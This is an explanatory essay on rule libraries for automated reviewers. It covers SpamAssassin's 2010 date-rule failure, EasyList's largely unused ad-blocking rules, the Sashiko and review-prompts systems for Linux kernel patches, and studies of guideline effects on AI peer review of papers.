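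| Feature of the message | Points on 31 December | Points on 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly images, with little text | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Subject line in capitals | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sign of a legitimate sender | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Date in 2010 or later | 0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 5.2 |

The first copy reaches the customer and the second goes to the spam folder, although the shop has changed nothing. The rule in effect lowered the spam threshold for all mail. SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason explained in a blog post, *SAY2K10 Doh* (jmason.ie, 2010), that the rule's 3.5 points left a message needing only 1.5 more to count as spam. During the first 13 hours of the year, this produced a false positive rate of 2%. Most legitimate mail evidently scored below 1.5 on the other rules, so it still got through. A filter that blocked every message matching any one rule would have blocked nearly all of it.

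The developers had known about the fault since Lee Maguire spotted it, 14 months before it could do any harm. Justin Mason corrected the rule in the development version of the program, but he forgot to copy the correction to the stable version, 3.2, which most people were running, and nobody else noticed. The project's wiki even had a note that the rule would match legitimate dates from 1 January 2010, and a user quoted the note in a bug report to Gentoo, a version of Linux that distributes SpamAssassin.

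The project reacted within a day of the fault becoming public. It released the corrected rule at about 19:00 UTC on 1 January, according to *NOTICE*, its official apology (O'Shea, 2010). An hour earlier, joey (2010) had complained in *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, that the update service was still supplying the old rule. Users who ran the update tool regularly then got the correction automatically. Others had to edit their files or wait for whoever had supplied their copy. Red Hat, one such supplier, issued a corrected package for its own customers (*SpamAssassin new year 2010 issue with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX 0.0*). People who copy a prompt file into their own project will be in the same position as the users without automatic updates if its author later finds a mistake.

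The correction replaced the "1 to 9" in the pattern with "2 to 9". As another LWN reader pointed out, this only postponed the problem to 2020. Justin Mason had expected the rule to drop out through the normal process before then, and after the failure he thought the project would probably remove it. SpamAssassin already had a better rule for the same purpose, which checked whether a message's date was more than 96 hours in the future. That rule compares the date with the current time, so it doesn't go out of date when the year changes. Writers of rules for AI reviewers can often do the same, for instance by telling the model to look up the current lock order in the source code instead of copying it into the prompt.

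Mason's explanation of the failure was mostly about people. He worked on SpamAssassin in his spare time, and he thought more developers with permission to change the code might have noticed that the stable version lacked the correction. He also thought that having many simple rules was risky without careful vetting, and that the optimiser should not give so many points to a simple rule unless a person had approved it. That last suggestion seems right, because a person reading the pattern could see that it would fail in 2010, as Maguire did, while no amount of mail from 2007 could have revealed the problem.

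O'Shea described it elsewhere as the project's first big mistake with a rule in ten years. Even allowing for faults that nobody noticed, this is a good record for a program with so many contributed rules. The project continued, and its developers released SpamAssassin 4.0 in December 2022. The method deserves more credit than the failure might suggest, because it kept out rules that would have done harm immediately. It did not protect against a rule that worked when the volunteers tested it but would start to fail on a particular date.

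### EasyList and the rules that never match

EasyList has no regular test of this kind. According to the project's history, Rick Petnel created the list in 2005 for an early ad-blocking extension and wanted it to be easy to understand and edit. It's now the standard list for blocking advertisements. The extensions and browsers that use it include Adblock Plus, uBlock Origin, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, according to the project's instructions for contributors.

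EasyList has three kinds of rule. Network rules stop the browser from fetching certain addresses, such as those of images in a folder called "ad". Exception rules allow particular addresses that a network rule would block. Element rules hide parts of a page after the browser has fetched it. In February 2019 the list had 71,217 rules, of which 47% were network rules, 9% exception rules and 44% element rules.

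*Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) examined nine years of EasyList's history, during which contributors added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146. Part of the growth came from a merger with another list in 2013, but most of it was steady. More than 6,000 people had registered on the project's forum, where users propose changes, yet five people had made 77% of the changes to the list itself. A handful of people therefore had to decide how to handle reports from a much larger group, and also maintain the rules they had already accepted.

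Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018 to find out how many rules had any effect. Half were the 5,000 most popular sites in the world, and the rest were a random sample from the top million. On each site, a program opened the home page and up to three other pages, recorded every address the browser requested, and later checked these against that day's list. The program let all the advertisements load, because blocking one could have prevented requests for others.

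Only 4,038 of the network and exception rules, or 9.84%, matched anything during the study, and about 5% of the rules were in use on an average day. Contributors added 2,202 rules during the study, roughly 30 a day, and 9.45% of those matched something, so the new rules were about as likely to be idle as the old ones.

In the test, 90% of EasyList's rules made no difference, which is surprising because the sample included the 5,000 most popular sites. Those rules were not necessarily useless, though. The program never logged in to a site or used it as a person would, and it ran from a US Amazon data centre, which some sites block. A rule for a small site outside the sample could not match, even if it worked well for that site's visitors. Snyder and colleagues also counted every match equally, and acknowledged that a rarely used rule might block something especially harmful. The results are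 from 2018, and the list has kept changing.

A rule's age was a poor guide to its value. One rule from September 2010, which blocks addresses containing ".com/ads/", matched 748,330 times. Among rules that matched at least once, those already in the list when the study began averaged about six matches a day, while those added later averaged fewer than one. The first contributors had probably dealt with the most common advertisements, leaving rarer ones for later. A community that automatically retired rules at a certain age could lose its best ones.

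Half of the rules that contributors eventually removed had been in the list for more than 3.8 years, which suggests that removal was slow for a list that typically changed about once an hour. The 3.8-year figure doesn't measure how long rules stay after they stop working, because some of them may have worked for most of that time. It also leaves out stale rules that nobody had removed.

A missing rule leaves an advertisement on somebody's screen, and a rule that blocks too much breaks a page or costs a company money. Somebody has a reason to complain about either, but nobody notices a rule that matches nothing. Under the instructions for contributors, the owner of a blocked site must identify the specific rule and explain why it shouldn't apply, and the editors won't remove a rule because of a company's promise or policy, since both can change. These are reasonable defences against advertisers,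 but they apply only to rules that somebody wants removed.

Some rules stop working because the people they are aimed at can read them. For example, one site moved an image from a folder called "ad" to one called "gen", and the rule for "ad" folders no longer caught it. Snyder and colleagues counted 1,612 cases in which an advertiser's material escaped a rule by moving to a different domain, although they found no sign that advertisers in general were evading the list. According to EasyList's documentation, some advertising companies watch the list's public record of changes to get around new rules. Authors could also study a public list of what an AI reviewer checks and fix a paper's wording without fixing the problem. This matters less for a coding convention, because the easiest way to satisfy the rule is usually to follow it.

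Unused rules also take up space that other rules need. Apple's phones allowed an ad blocker only 50,000 rules, and EasyList's network and exception rules took up about 40,000. This left little room for the extra lists that people need for sites in languages other than English. Unused instructions in a prompt file similarly take up a model's limited context, and public collections of skills can also grow faster than anyone prunes them.

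Deleting the idle rules isn't entirely safe, however. Snyder and colleagues tried a short list of 3,259 frequently used rules, which was faster but blocked some requests that the full list would have allowed, because they had also removed exceptions. Removing an exception makes the broader rule above it apply to more cases, even if that rule is unchanged. With the short list, the browser also contacted nearly 18,000 more outside companies' addresses than with the full list, which they attribute to the missing network rules. That difference may exaggerate the harm, since a third run with almost complete blocking contacted nearly as many addresses as the short-list run, so the websites had probably changed between runs.

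The third run used a method that kept every rule. The browser checked each request against the short list first and let it go ahead if nothing matched. It then checked the remaining rules, about 36,000, in the background and moved any that matched to the short list for next time. Over the 10,000 sites, 138 unwanted requests got through before the background check found a match, and 186 rules moved to the short list. Snyder and colleagues report that this reduced the delay from checking by 62.5% while keeping more than 99% of the blocking. Adding a rule after a miss is acceptable for advertisements, because one that loads once does little harm, but a reviewer that skipped a rare rule about memory safety might let a serious bug into a release before anyone realized the rule was still needed.

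## Review prompts for the Linux kernel

Like EasyList, the Linux kernel receives far more proposed changes than its experts can examine. In *Learning From Developers*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the mailing list for memory management, one of the kernel's core subsystems. The list carried 17,108 emails in 2015 and 49,855 in 2025, counting only up to November. Of 1,633 patches sampled from 2024, 53.2% got no review. Kernel developers have responded by writing down what a reviewer of each subsystem should know and giving the text to language models.

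### Mason's prompts

Chris Mason of Meta (not the Justin Mason who worked on SpamAssassin) publishes the kernel review prompts in a library called review-prompts. He wrote them for Claude, but Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, reports that they also work with Google's Gemini.

According to the library's introductory page, *Review Prompts for AI-Assisted Code Review*, an agent working in a copy of the kernel source loads a skill automatically and opens other files as it needs them. The file review-core.md contains instructions for conducting a review, while the subsystem guides contain facts about the code. One of these guides, mm-vma.md, covers the memory areas whose locks were the first example of a domain rule. Another file is a guide to false positives. *Running AI Reviews Locally*, NIPA AIR's instructions for repeating the reviews on the kernel's networking list, tells the user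 to supply the range of commits for this guide, presumably so that the model can check whether another patch in the series fixes an apparent problem.

At first, a single prompt covered the whole review. Mason (2026), in *[RFC] AI review prompt updates*, announced a version that divides the review into tasks. A script extracts the changed functions and types and records which functions call which, so the model doesn't have to. Separate tasks then review each chunk of the patch, search old mailing-list discussions and write the report.

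The new version also calls for extra scrutiny of patches that mention syzkaller, a program that looks for kernel bugs by trying huge numbers of unusual operations. The old prompts had the AI look for bugs in a proposed change but not check whether the reason for the change was sound. Mason said the new version caught more bugs and often used fewer tokens, but gave no figures. The old prompts stayed in the library so others could compare the two versions.

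### Sashiko's stages

Sashiko is a larger system that draws on the same library. Gushchin (2026) announced it on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. It reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others, and at launch it used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for the model, and the Linux Foundation owns the code. In the LWN article *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) warned that Google would probably stop paying one day, and hoped that developers would still be able to review patches themselves when it did.

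The project's own description, Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, lists eleven stages:

| Stage | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Work out the purpose of the patch and look for flaws in its design |
| 2 | Compare the code with what the author says it does |
| 3 | Trace how the code runs, looking for logic errors and unhandled failures |
| 4 | Look for memory leaks and for memory used after its release |
| 5 | Check locks and other coordination between tasks |
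| 6 | Look for security holes |
| 7 | Check how drivers deal with hardware |
| 8 | Merge duplicate concerns |
| 9 | Compare the concerns with those that earlier stages dismissed |
| 10 | Verify the remaining concerns, drop false positives and estimate severity |
| 11 | Write the review as a polite email with comments beside the code |

Suppose Sashiko reviews the helper function grow_region(), which takes a VMA lock and relies on its callers to hold the mmap lock. Stage 5 finds no mmap lock in the function and raises a concern. Stage 3 has traced the callers, found that each one takes the lock, and dismissed the same concern. Stage 9 checks both conclusions against the code and drops the concern if every caller takes the lock. If any caller doesn't, stage 10 rates the concern's severity and the author gets an email.

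This is a reasonable defence against the false alarm that an inference engine would have raised. But a language model carries out the checking stages too, so a mistake about the lock could survive all eleven. Gushchin acknowledged in May that the same model with the same prompts gives different results each time, and that different models find different bugs.

### How good the reviews are

When kernel developers fix a bug, they normally add a "Fixes:" tag that names the commit that introduced it. Gushchin used these tags to collect 1,000 recent bugs, without filtering out the difficult ones, and Sashiko found 53% of them. A couple of months earlier, the figure had been in the low 30s.

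Gushchin stressed that human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, and the project's description calls the result "in some sense" better than human. The test can't support that comparison because it included only bugs that people had let through. It left out everything they caught, and Sashiko might have missed many of those. The test is still valuable because it shows that Sashiko could find about half of the bugs that had slipped past the existing process. Some of the rest, such as build failures, are nearly impossible to spot by reading.

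A test on known bugs also doesn't measure false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every line would do well on it. Gushchin found false positives much harder to measure. From manual checks, he judged that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial points. According to the project's description, limited manual reviews put false positives "well within 20% range", with most of them borderline.

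Other evidence suggests that Sashiko is much weaker on design. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied choices between working alternatives. In one patch, the author could clear a large block of memory with a function that favours speed or with one that lets other tasks run partway through. Neither is a bug, and the better choice depends on how the kernel is set up.

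They built a test from 72 real patch series in which human reviewers had raised 79 such trade-offs. Sashiko did better than the other existing systems, but its F1 score was only 0.213. F1 runs from 0 to 1, rising when a system finds the known trade-offs and falling when its reports match none of them. The human reviewers probably did not mention every valid trade-off, so some of the reports that lowered the score may have been sound. Even so, the low score matters because design takes up so much of a reviewer's time. In a sample of replies from the past decade, Lin and colleagues found that 40% were mainly about design and 8.2% about bugs and security.

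### Whether the prompts deserve the credit

Gushchin attributes the rise from the low 30s to the low 50s to better models, changes in the review stages and better subsystem prompts. All three changed over the same period, so we can't tell from the figures how much the prompts contributed. If the new model produced nearly all of the gain, the effort of writing guides would be hard to justify on this evidence. Running the same model through the same stages on the same 1,000 bugs, several times with the guides and several times without them, would settle the question. Sashiko comes with a benchmark tool that could be a starting point, but Gushchin and Mason have not published such a comparison.

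The closest substitute is FLINT, a reviewer that Lin and colleagues built. It extracts rules from old mailing-list discussions, merges similar ones, and retrieves those relevant to a new patch. One rule covers code that must keep running whatever happens, such as the code that writes files to disk. A patch to that code must not add a memory request that could fail, unless there is a fallback. FLINT stores each rule with the messages it came from and their authors, so a developer can check whether the rule reflects what people said.

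On bugs involving several tasks at once, FLINT covered more of the known problems than a language model alone, by 21% in one comparison and 14% in another. Its false positive rate was 35%, compared with roughly 56% for the model alone. This is fair evidence that rules drawn from experts' discussions can help. But FLINT also works in several stages and filters its findings, which the model alone did not do, so the improvement can't all be credited to the rules. A language model also judged how well each report covered the known bug, though Lin and colleagues found that its judgements were close to people's.

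Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of their own system, DesignLore, more carefully. DesignLore collects past design decisions from review threads, including the options people considered and the reasons for the final choice. When a new patch raises a similar question, DesignLore gives the model the old decision. It scored 0.259 on the test where Sashiko scored 0.213, at about half the cost. When they added its parts one at a time, the largest gain came with the procedure for planning the review and validating the findings, not with the stored decisions.

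That result complicates a view that Mason and Gushchin have both expressed, that a model needs facts about the kernel more than instructions on how to work. In December 2025 Mason reported removing most of the procedure from the prompts to concentrate on the kernel's internals. Gushchin, whom Lorenzo Stoakes quotes in a later reply, wanted to keep instructions separate from facts so that different tools could share the facts. Gushchin also warned in the announcement that long documentation might do more harm than good, and recommended a short list of things that are hard to grasp from the code.

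The two positions may be compatible. A good procedure makes the model check possible bugs against the source code, and a fact such as an unwritten locking convention helps it spot them in the first place. Sashiko's stages are themselves a procedure, so Mason's cuts don't prove that instructions are useless. DesignLore's result concerns design trade-offs, and stored facts could be more valuable for locking bugs.

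Gushchin later suggested that prompts should leave out what the model already knows. Large models have almost certainly seen the kernel's source code in training, so the prompts need to cover only what has changed since then and "tribal knowledge", such as the outcome of a hallway conversation at a conference. Gushchin hoped to generate prompts by removing the known material from the kernel's documentation. The idea is sensible, but it makes the right contents of a guide depend on the model reading it. A guide trimmed for one model might omit facts that a weaker one needs and include many that a later one already knows. Gushchin described the setups as "very fragile", since he and Mason used different models, tools and procedures and could hardly test each other's.

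### Must authors answer?

The argument over Sashiko began within days of its launch. Alden (2026) reports in LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* that Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management subsystem, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. Stoakes, who maintains part of that subsystem, and others objected.

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) summarises the disagreement. Morton's first rule was not to add bugs, and he pointed out that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews found a real one. Stoakes replied that this counted reviews, not comments, and that maintainers already had too much to do. If Sashiko writes ten reviews with three comments each, and six of the reviews contain exactly one correct comment, the hit rate is 60% by review but only 20% by comment (6 of 30). Under Morton's proposal, patch authors would have to answer all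 30 comments.

Exelbierd's data allow a rougher estimate for real reviews. He had the text of 204 memory-management reviews, which contained 466 findings. If 60% of those reviews contained at least one real bug, at least 122 findings were right, or 26% of the total. The true share could be far higher, because a review may contain several correct findings, so Morton's figure doesn't settle Stoakes's question.

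Exelbierd was investigating two other complaints. One was that authors were blamed for bugs that were already there, because Sashiko reads the surrounding code as well as the patch. He searched the reviews for phrases such as "not introduced by this patch" and identified about 9% of findings as this kind. Most authors received none, but in the 19% of reviews where these findings were concentrated, they took up 28% of the text on average.

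A reader of LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026) pointed out that the search could only find old bugs that Sashiko had described as old, so the 9% figure is probably too low. Kernel developer Paul McKenney commented there that such bugs still need fixing, but not necessarily by the person who sent the patch, especially if that person is a newcomer.

The other complaint was that Sashiko kept reporting the same old bugs to everyone who touched the nearby code. Exelbierd compared the wording of reviews within each of 16 subsystems and found only one pair of nearly identical findings, both about similar patches from one author. That is reassuring, but the comparison could miss repeats because a language model can describe the same bug in different words.

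By May, reviews were also reaching developers by email, and one caused a new dispute because Sashiko's bot had issued a "Reviewed-by" tag. Kernel developers add this tag to a patch to state that they have examined it and consider it fit to include. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, protested that a tool could not make this statement because it was not a person. He also estimated that 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false positives. Guenter Roeck replied that in his experience 80–90% were true, and that he trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than people's.

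Neither man had counted, but each could be roughly right about the patches he handles. Gushchin had said at the launch that some subsystems had good prompts and others did not. Danilo Krummrich found the reviews "very decent" for code in C but not yet as good for code in Rust, a newer language in the kernel. An average over the whole kernel would hide these differences, and a maintainer in a badly covered area has little reason to care about the average. Kozlowski had stopped reading the reviews and asked not to receive them, much as clinicians dismiss alerts after too many useless ones.

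Others thought the false positives were tolerable. Bonzini (2026), replying to *Everyone insane or what?*, wrote that most developers he had talked to found the rate acceptable. He added that human maintainers raise false positives too, but "we just call them questions". Ts'o compared Sashiko to a closed-source testing bot from Intel, which kernel developers had accepted because its reports were useful and contained little noise. He said the ext4 file system developers had decided to treat Sashiko the same way.

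Laurent Pinchart's objection in Kozlowski's thread would apply even if the reviews became more accurate. Maintainers put up with a newcomer's first reviews, which may also be poor, because the newcomer learns. A bot sends many more reviews and does not learn from the replies. Pinchart also regarded the use of closed models as an ethical decision for each person, so he strongly opposed forcing authors to act on the results. Maintainers who see a recurring mistake can improve the prompts by adding a fact to the guide, even if the model can't learn. But somebody has to do that work, and the author who had to refute the false report may not be allowed to change the guide.

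Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, reports that Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on its code, rejected the more radical objections in July, saying that Linux was not an "anti-AI" project and that AI was a useful tool. Sashiko had set off that argument as well. Stoakes had written in April that language models were very good at code review and that he was excited to use them, but he objected to the noise and to an obligation to respond to it.

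A technical method may reduce both. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes ReproCue, which tries to write a program that triggers the bug a reviewer has reported. If the kernel then fails as predicted, nobody needs to argue about whether the bug is real. A failed attempt is a poor reason to dismiss a report, though, because some real bugs depend on rare timing or unusual hardware and are hard to trigger on purpose. The method also wouldn't help with comments about design, where there is nothing to trigger.

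### Who answers for the guides

The accuracy of the reviews depends partly on the guides, and in January Stoakes had warned that documentation with subtle mistakes was worse than none. He suggested that maintainers with the right expertise sign off on the documentation, and Mason agreed. The goal had always been for each subsystem's maintainers to own its guide. For subsystems whose maintainers weren't interested, Mason proposed limiting the guides to obviously correct details or not running the reviews. By then, maintainers had contributed the guides for the scheduler and the NFS file system, and others had reviewed the material on two more subsystems.

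Most of the text, however, was AI-generated. In April, Stoakes remarked that nobody was suggesting using language models to write documentation, which he was very much against. He had recently rejected some memory-management documentation as "AI slop". Mason replied that the subsystem guides were mostly AI-generated and that he expected reviews to find mistakes in them. Stoakes had not known this. Mason had linked to the guide on memory areas, and Stoakes joked that he now felt an urge to correct it. Mason answered that this was the intention, and that six memory-management files were waiting for him.

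In MYCIN's interviews, the expert spoke first. Mason instead gave an expert a draft that probably contained mistakes. Correcting a draft is less work than starting from a blank page, and a draft may prompt corrections that an interview would not. But the model uses the draft before the expert has reviewed it. If the expert never does, a plausible mistake in the guide can lead to plausible but false reports on every patch the guide covers.

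Several developers wanted to move the guides into the kernel's own source, partly to keep them up to date. Each version of the kernel would then carry the guide that matched it. Some old versions stay in use for years, and a rule about locks that is right for one version may be wrong for the next. Mason expected a single outside library for all versions to fill up with exceptions for particular ones.

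Sean Christopherson, who works on KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines, preferred to put the facts in the ordinary documentation. The experts already review changes to it and could update it together with the code, and people could read it too. He thought it would be a shame if some of the kernel's best documentation were buried in AI prompts. His proposal would avoid having two descriptions of the same lock, which could come to contradict each other. Developers would still need time to write the documentation, but Christopherson hoped that AI review might persuade employers to pay for that time.

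The idea of moving the prompt files into the kernel tree came up again at the 2026 summit of the developers responsible for storage, file systems and memory management. According to Tabba, the idea had support, but the meeting did not decide what standard the files must meet or who would be responsible for them.

Tabba wrote the guides for KVM and for arm64, a family of processors, and has seen both fail. One claim was wrong from the start, and another became wrong when the code changed. For a developers' conference in Prague in October 2026, he proposed a session on treating the guides like code. Each guide would have an owner named in MAINTAINERS, the file that already lists who is responsible for each part of the kernel. The owner need not maintain the code itself. Every claim would cite the source code or a hardware specification, and every rule would come with a real patch whose correct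 verdict is known.

Suppose a developer changes the order of two locks but forgets to update the guide. The citation would lead a reader to the new code, and the stored patch could reveal that the reviewer now reached the wrong verdict, but only if the patch was current. With a patch from before the change, the old rule would still give the old answer and the test would pass. Tabba also acknowledged that no mechanical check can guarantee that a model with a correct guide will reach the right verdict. When a test fails, a maintainer would therefore have to find out whether the rule was wrong or the model had ignored it.

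Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel maintainers decided to stop requiring an "Assisted-by" tag on patches written with AI's help. This was the best-publicised decision of October, but it did not settle who should own a guide or whether authors must answer a bot.

Posch also describes a post from August in which Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, said there was now a budget for running Meta's models on patches. Each patch goes to several leading models, to try to weed out claims that one of them has invented. This should work well against random inventions, since different models are unlikely to make up the same one. It would be less effective against a mistake in a guide. If all the models read the same wrong sentence about a lock, they may well produce the same false report, and their agreement would make it more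 convincing.

In November Google published its own account of the project, *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, in which Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, and that better coding agents do not remove this limit on their own. The same limit applies to the guides, because the people who could judge whether a sentence about a kernel lock is correct are mostly the people whose shortage of time led to Sashiko.

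## Guidelines and skills for AI reviewers of research papers

Journals and conferences have long given their human reviewers written guidelines, so people writing rules for AI reviewers have plenty to start from. It is harder to find out whether the rules help, because an objection to a paper's reasoning can rarely be tested the way a kernel developer can sometimes settle an argument about a bug by triggering it. Researchers have instead mostly compared AI reviewers with human ones, either by the scores they give or by what judges think of their comments.

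### An experiment with reviewer guidelines

Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, had the same models review the same papers with and without written guidelines. Sashiko still lacks such a comparison. They drew 1,500 papers at random from the 2024 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had three open models score each one from 1 to 10. They chose models that are small by current standards so that others could repeat the work cheaply.

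They compared the scores with the average human score for each paper, using the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

```
RMSE = √( average of (model's score − average human score)² )
```

Suppose a model misses the human average by 1 point on two papers and by 4 points on a third. The squared misses are 1, 1 and 16, which average 6, and the RMSE is the square root of 6, or about 2.4. This is higher than the average miss of 2 points because squaring gives large misses more weight. A lower RMSE means closer agreement.

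The official guidelines came from ICLR, NeurIPS (another machine learning conference) and ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing service for computational linguistics. Li and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite each guideline as short instructions, and had Google's Gemini distil checklists from human reviews.

| Instructions | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
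| ARR, official text | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| ICLR, official text | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| NeurIPS, official text | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| ARR, rewritten | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| ICLR, rewritten | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| NeurIPS, rewritten | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| Checklist from "good" reviews | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Checklist from "bad" reviews | 3.14 | 3.06 | 3.69 |
| "Good" checklist, scored by points | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |
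| "Bad" checklist, scored by points | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.62 |

The official NeurIPS text gave the lowest error for every model. Li and colleagues conclude that guidelines improve automated review and write that the error fell consistently across all the models, but their results include exceptions. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a slightly higher error with the official ARR text than with no guideline (3.18 against 3.06), and the rewritten NeurIPS text didn't help it either.

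Some of the improvement may have come from an explanation of the scoring scale rather than from the guidelines themselves. Prompts without a guideline stated only that scores ran from 1 to 10, while every prompt with a guideline also explained that 5 is borderline and 8 means acceptance. That explanation alone could have changed the scores of a model that had been treating 8 as an ordinary mark. But it was the same for all the guidelines, so it can't account for the differences between them.

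When ChatGPT rewrote the NeurIPS guideline, the first model's error rose from 2.07 to 3.08, which erased the whole gain, and the other two models also did worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to presentation, since ChatGPT was supposed to keep the same criteria, but it seems to have dropped some of them. They print a review that one model wrote under the official text, and it refers to numbered checklist questions on topics such as sharing code and reporting error bars. The rewritten text has no such checklist. The rewritten guidelines for all three conferences gave errors between 2.97 and 3.32, so the checklist may well have been what set NeurIPS apart.

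The ARR guideline, by contrast, worked a little better for all three models after ChatGPT rewrote it. This is plausible because much of the official text is about the reviewer's job rather than the paper. For example, the current version of ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* has sections on setting aside time in a calendar and on rewards and penalties for reviewers. Having a model shorten a community's rules could make them work better or worse, and the community would need to rerun its regression cases to find out which.

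### Checklists from reviews, and scoring by points

To make the distilled checklists, Li and colleagues graded human reviews on features such as length, use of references, and whether the tone matched the score. Gemini then turned 30 of the highest-graded reviews into one checklist and 30 of the lowest-graded into another. For two of the three models, the checklist from the lowest-graded reviews worked better. Either the grades were a poor measure of a review's quality, or any 30 reviews produce much the same checklist. Both checklists ask about novelty, weak comparisons and unclear writing, questions the models could probably have produced without the reviews. A review also contains only what its writer put into words, and the experience with MYCIN's physicians had shown that this can leave out much of what an expert knows.

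Scoring by points was worse in every case. The model answered ten questions about the signs of a good paper, adding a point for each yes, and ten about the signs of a bad one, subtracting a point for each yes. A formula then converted the total, which ran from −10 to +10, into a score from 1 to 10. With both checklists in the table, these scores were further from the human scores than those the model gave with no guideline.

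One reason is that every question counts equally. Suppose a paper has eight of the ten good features and two of the ten faults. Its total is 6, which the formula converts to 8, and that counts as an acceptance. If one of those faults is an unfair comparison behind the main result, a human reviewer might reject the paper for that alone.

The "good" checklist also lists some questions as faults when a yes is a point in the paper's favor. They include "Is there enough detail to reproduce the work?" and a question about whether the results support the main claims, so a sound paper loses a point for each under the scoring rule. A model reading the checklist as text can infer each question's purpose from the accompanying description. When it has to turn each yes into a fixed number, it is closer to an inference engine, and a badly worded rule does the same damage as it would in a rule base.

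These mistakes can't fully explain the result, because the "bad" checklist also did worse with points, even though it had no reversed questions that would penalise good papers. Still, the experiment is better evidence against this rubric than against rubrics in general. A community could give a fatal flaw more weight, or use the questions to find problems without scoring the paper.

### What agreement with human scores can show

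An AI reviewer with a low RMSE is good at predicting the average score that a particular group of reviewers would give. This is useful to a conference that wants AI scores on the same scale as human ones, but RMSE doesn't measure whether the AI's comments are true, and it can be misleading even about the scores.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, gave three models ICLR's reviewing guidelines and had them score 50 papers from its 2026 round. Human reviewers averaged 4.3, GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and the two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, both averaged 7.9. GPT-5 still ranked the papers in roughly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.62 (1 would be a perfect match). The open models' scores did not correlate significantly with the human scores.

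GPT-5's scores have an average gap of 2.5 points from the human scores, so its RMSE must be at least 2.5. Given the spread of the human scores, a program that gave every paper 4.3 without reading it would have an RMSE of about 1.2. By this measure the program would be twice as good as GPT-5, although it couldn't tell the best paper from the worst.

The same problem affects the guideline experiment. If the models' scores started out too high, a guideline could reduce the error just by lowering them. Li and colleagues' plots for Qwen3-30B-A3B do give some evidence of a real improvement. Without a guideline, the scores bunch around one value, but adding the NeurIPS text spreads them out and makes them follow the human scores more closely. A correlation for each guideline would have been more convincing.

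Their sample review shows how a guideline might lower the error for a poor reason. The model gave the paper a 6 and criticized it in part for not discussing harm to society, which the checklist required, although the model also wrote that direct harm was less likely in this kind of work. The checklist was also from NeurIPS, while the paper was an ICLR submission. When a reviewer is too generous, almost any extra reason to deduct marks will bring its scores closer to those of human reviewers.

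Another approach is to have specialists judge each criticism in a review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. This method can detect an incorrect criticism even when the review's score is right, but it is slow, at nearly ten minutes per criticism.

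The study found that criticisms overlapped at a rate of 21.0% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% for pairs of people. A second AI reviewer is therefore unlikely to add as much as a second person would. A shared rule library could narrow the range of criticisms further, since every reviewer that loads it will look for the same things.

### K-Dense's peer-review skill

Kassis and colleagues' library for research work, which their company K-Dense maintains, includes a skill for reviewing manuscripts. Public Agent Wiki's *peer-review skill (K-Dense scientific-agent-skills)* reproduces version 2.2. The skill doesn't score papers or recommend accepting or rejecting them. It is meant to help a human reviewer, who must read the whole paper, check every statement in the draft and rewrite the comments.

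The agent must first confirm that the user may share the manuscript and that the journal allows AI assistance. A script stops the review if the user hasn't declared this, but it can't check whether the declaration is true. The precaution is sensible because Fichtl and colleagues found in May 2026 that 28 of 48 leading medical journals prohibited reviewers from using AI. K-Dense's skill keeps an unpublished manuscript on the user's machine by default, whereas Turner's searches the literature through an outside service.

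The agent then identifies the type of study and picks a reporting guideline, a published list of what authors should disclose. For a randomised trial, this is CONSORT 2025, which has 30 main items, including how the researchers assigned participants to groups and how many dropped out. For experiments on live animals, it is ARRIVE. The agent then links each central claim to the result that supports it, and examines the design and statistics in a set order. Each comment must give a location, an observation, the evidence or criterion supporting the observation, why it matters and what the author should do.

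If a paper treats 300 cells from three mice as independent, the skill's notes on common problems advise the agent to ask the authors to define the unit of analysis and account for the dependence between cells. They also warn against assuming that one popular statistical method is always the remedy. Other notes warn against fixed rules such as "n < 30 is too small", because the right sample size depends on the effect and the design. The notes include reasons, which MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did not, and the agent can use those reasons when a case is unusual.

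K-Dense's skill distinguishes a complete report from a good study. A trial can report all 30 CONSORT items and still be badly designed, and a sound trial can omit several. K-Dense therefore forbids the agent to turn missing items into an automatic score, much like the one the points system in the guideline experiment produced from its checklists.

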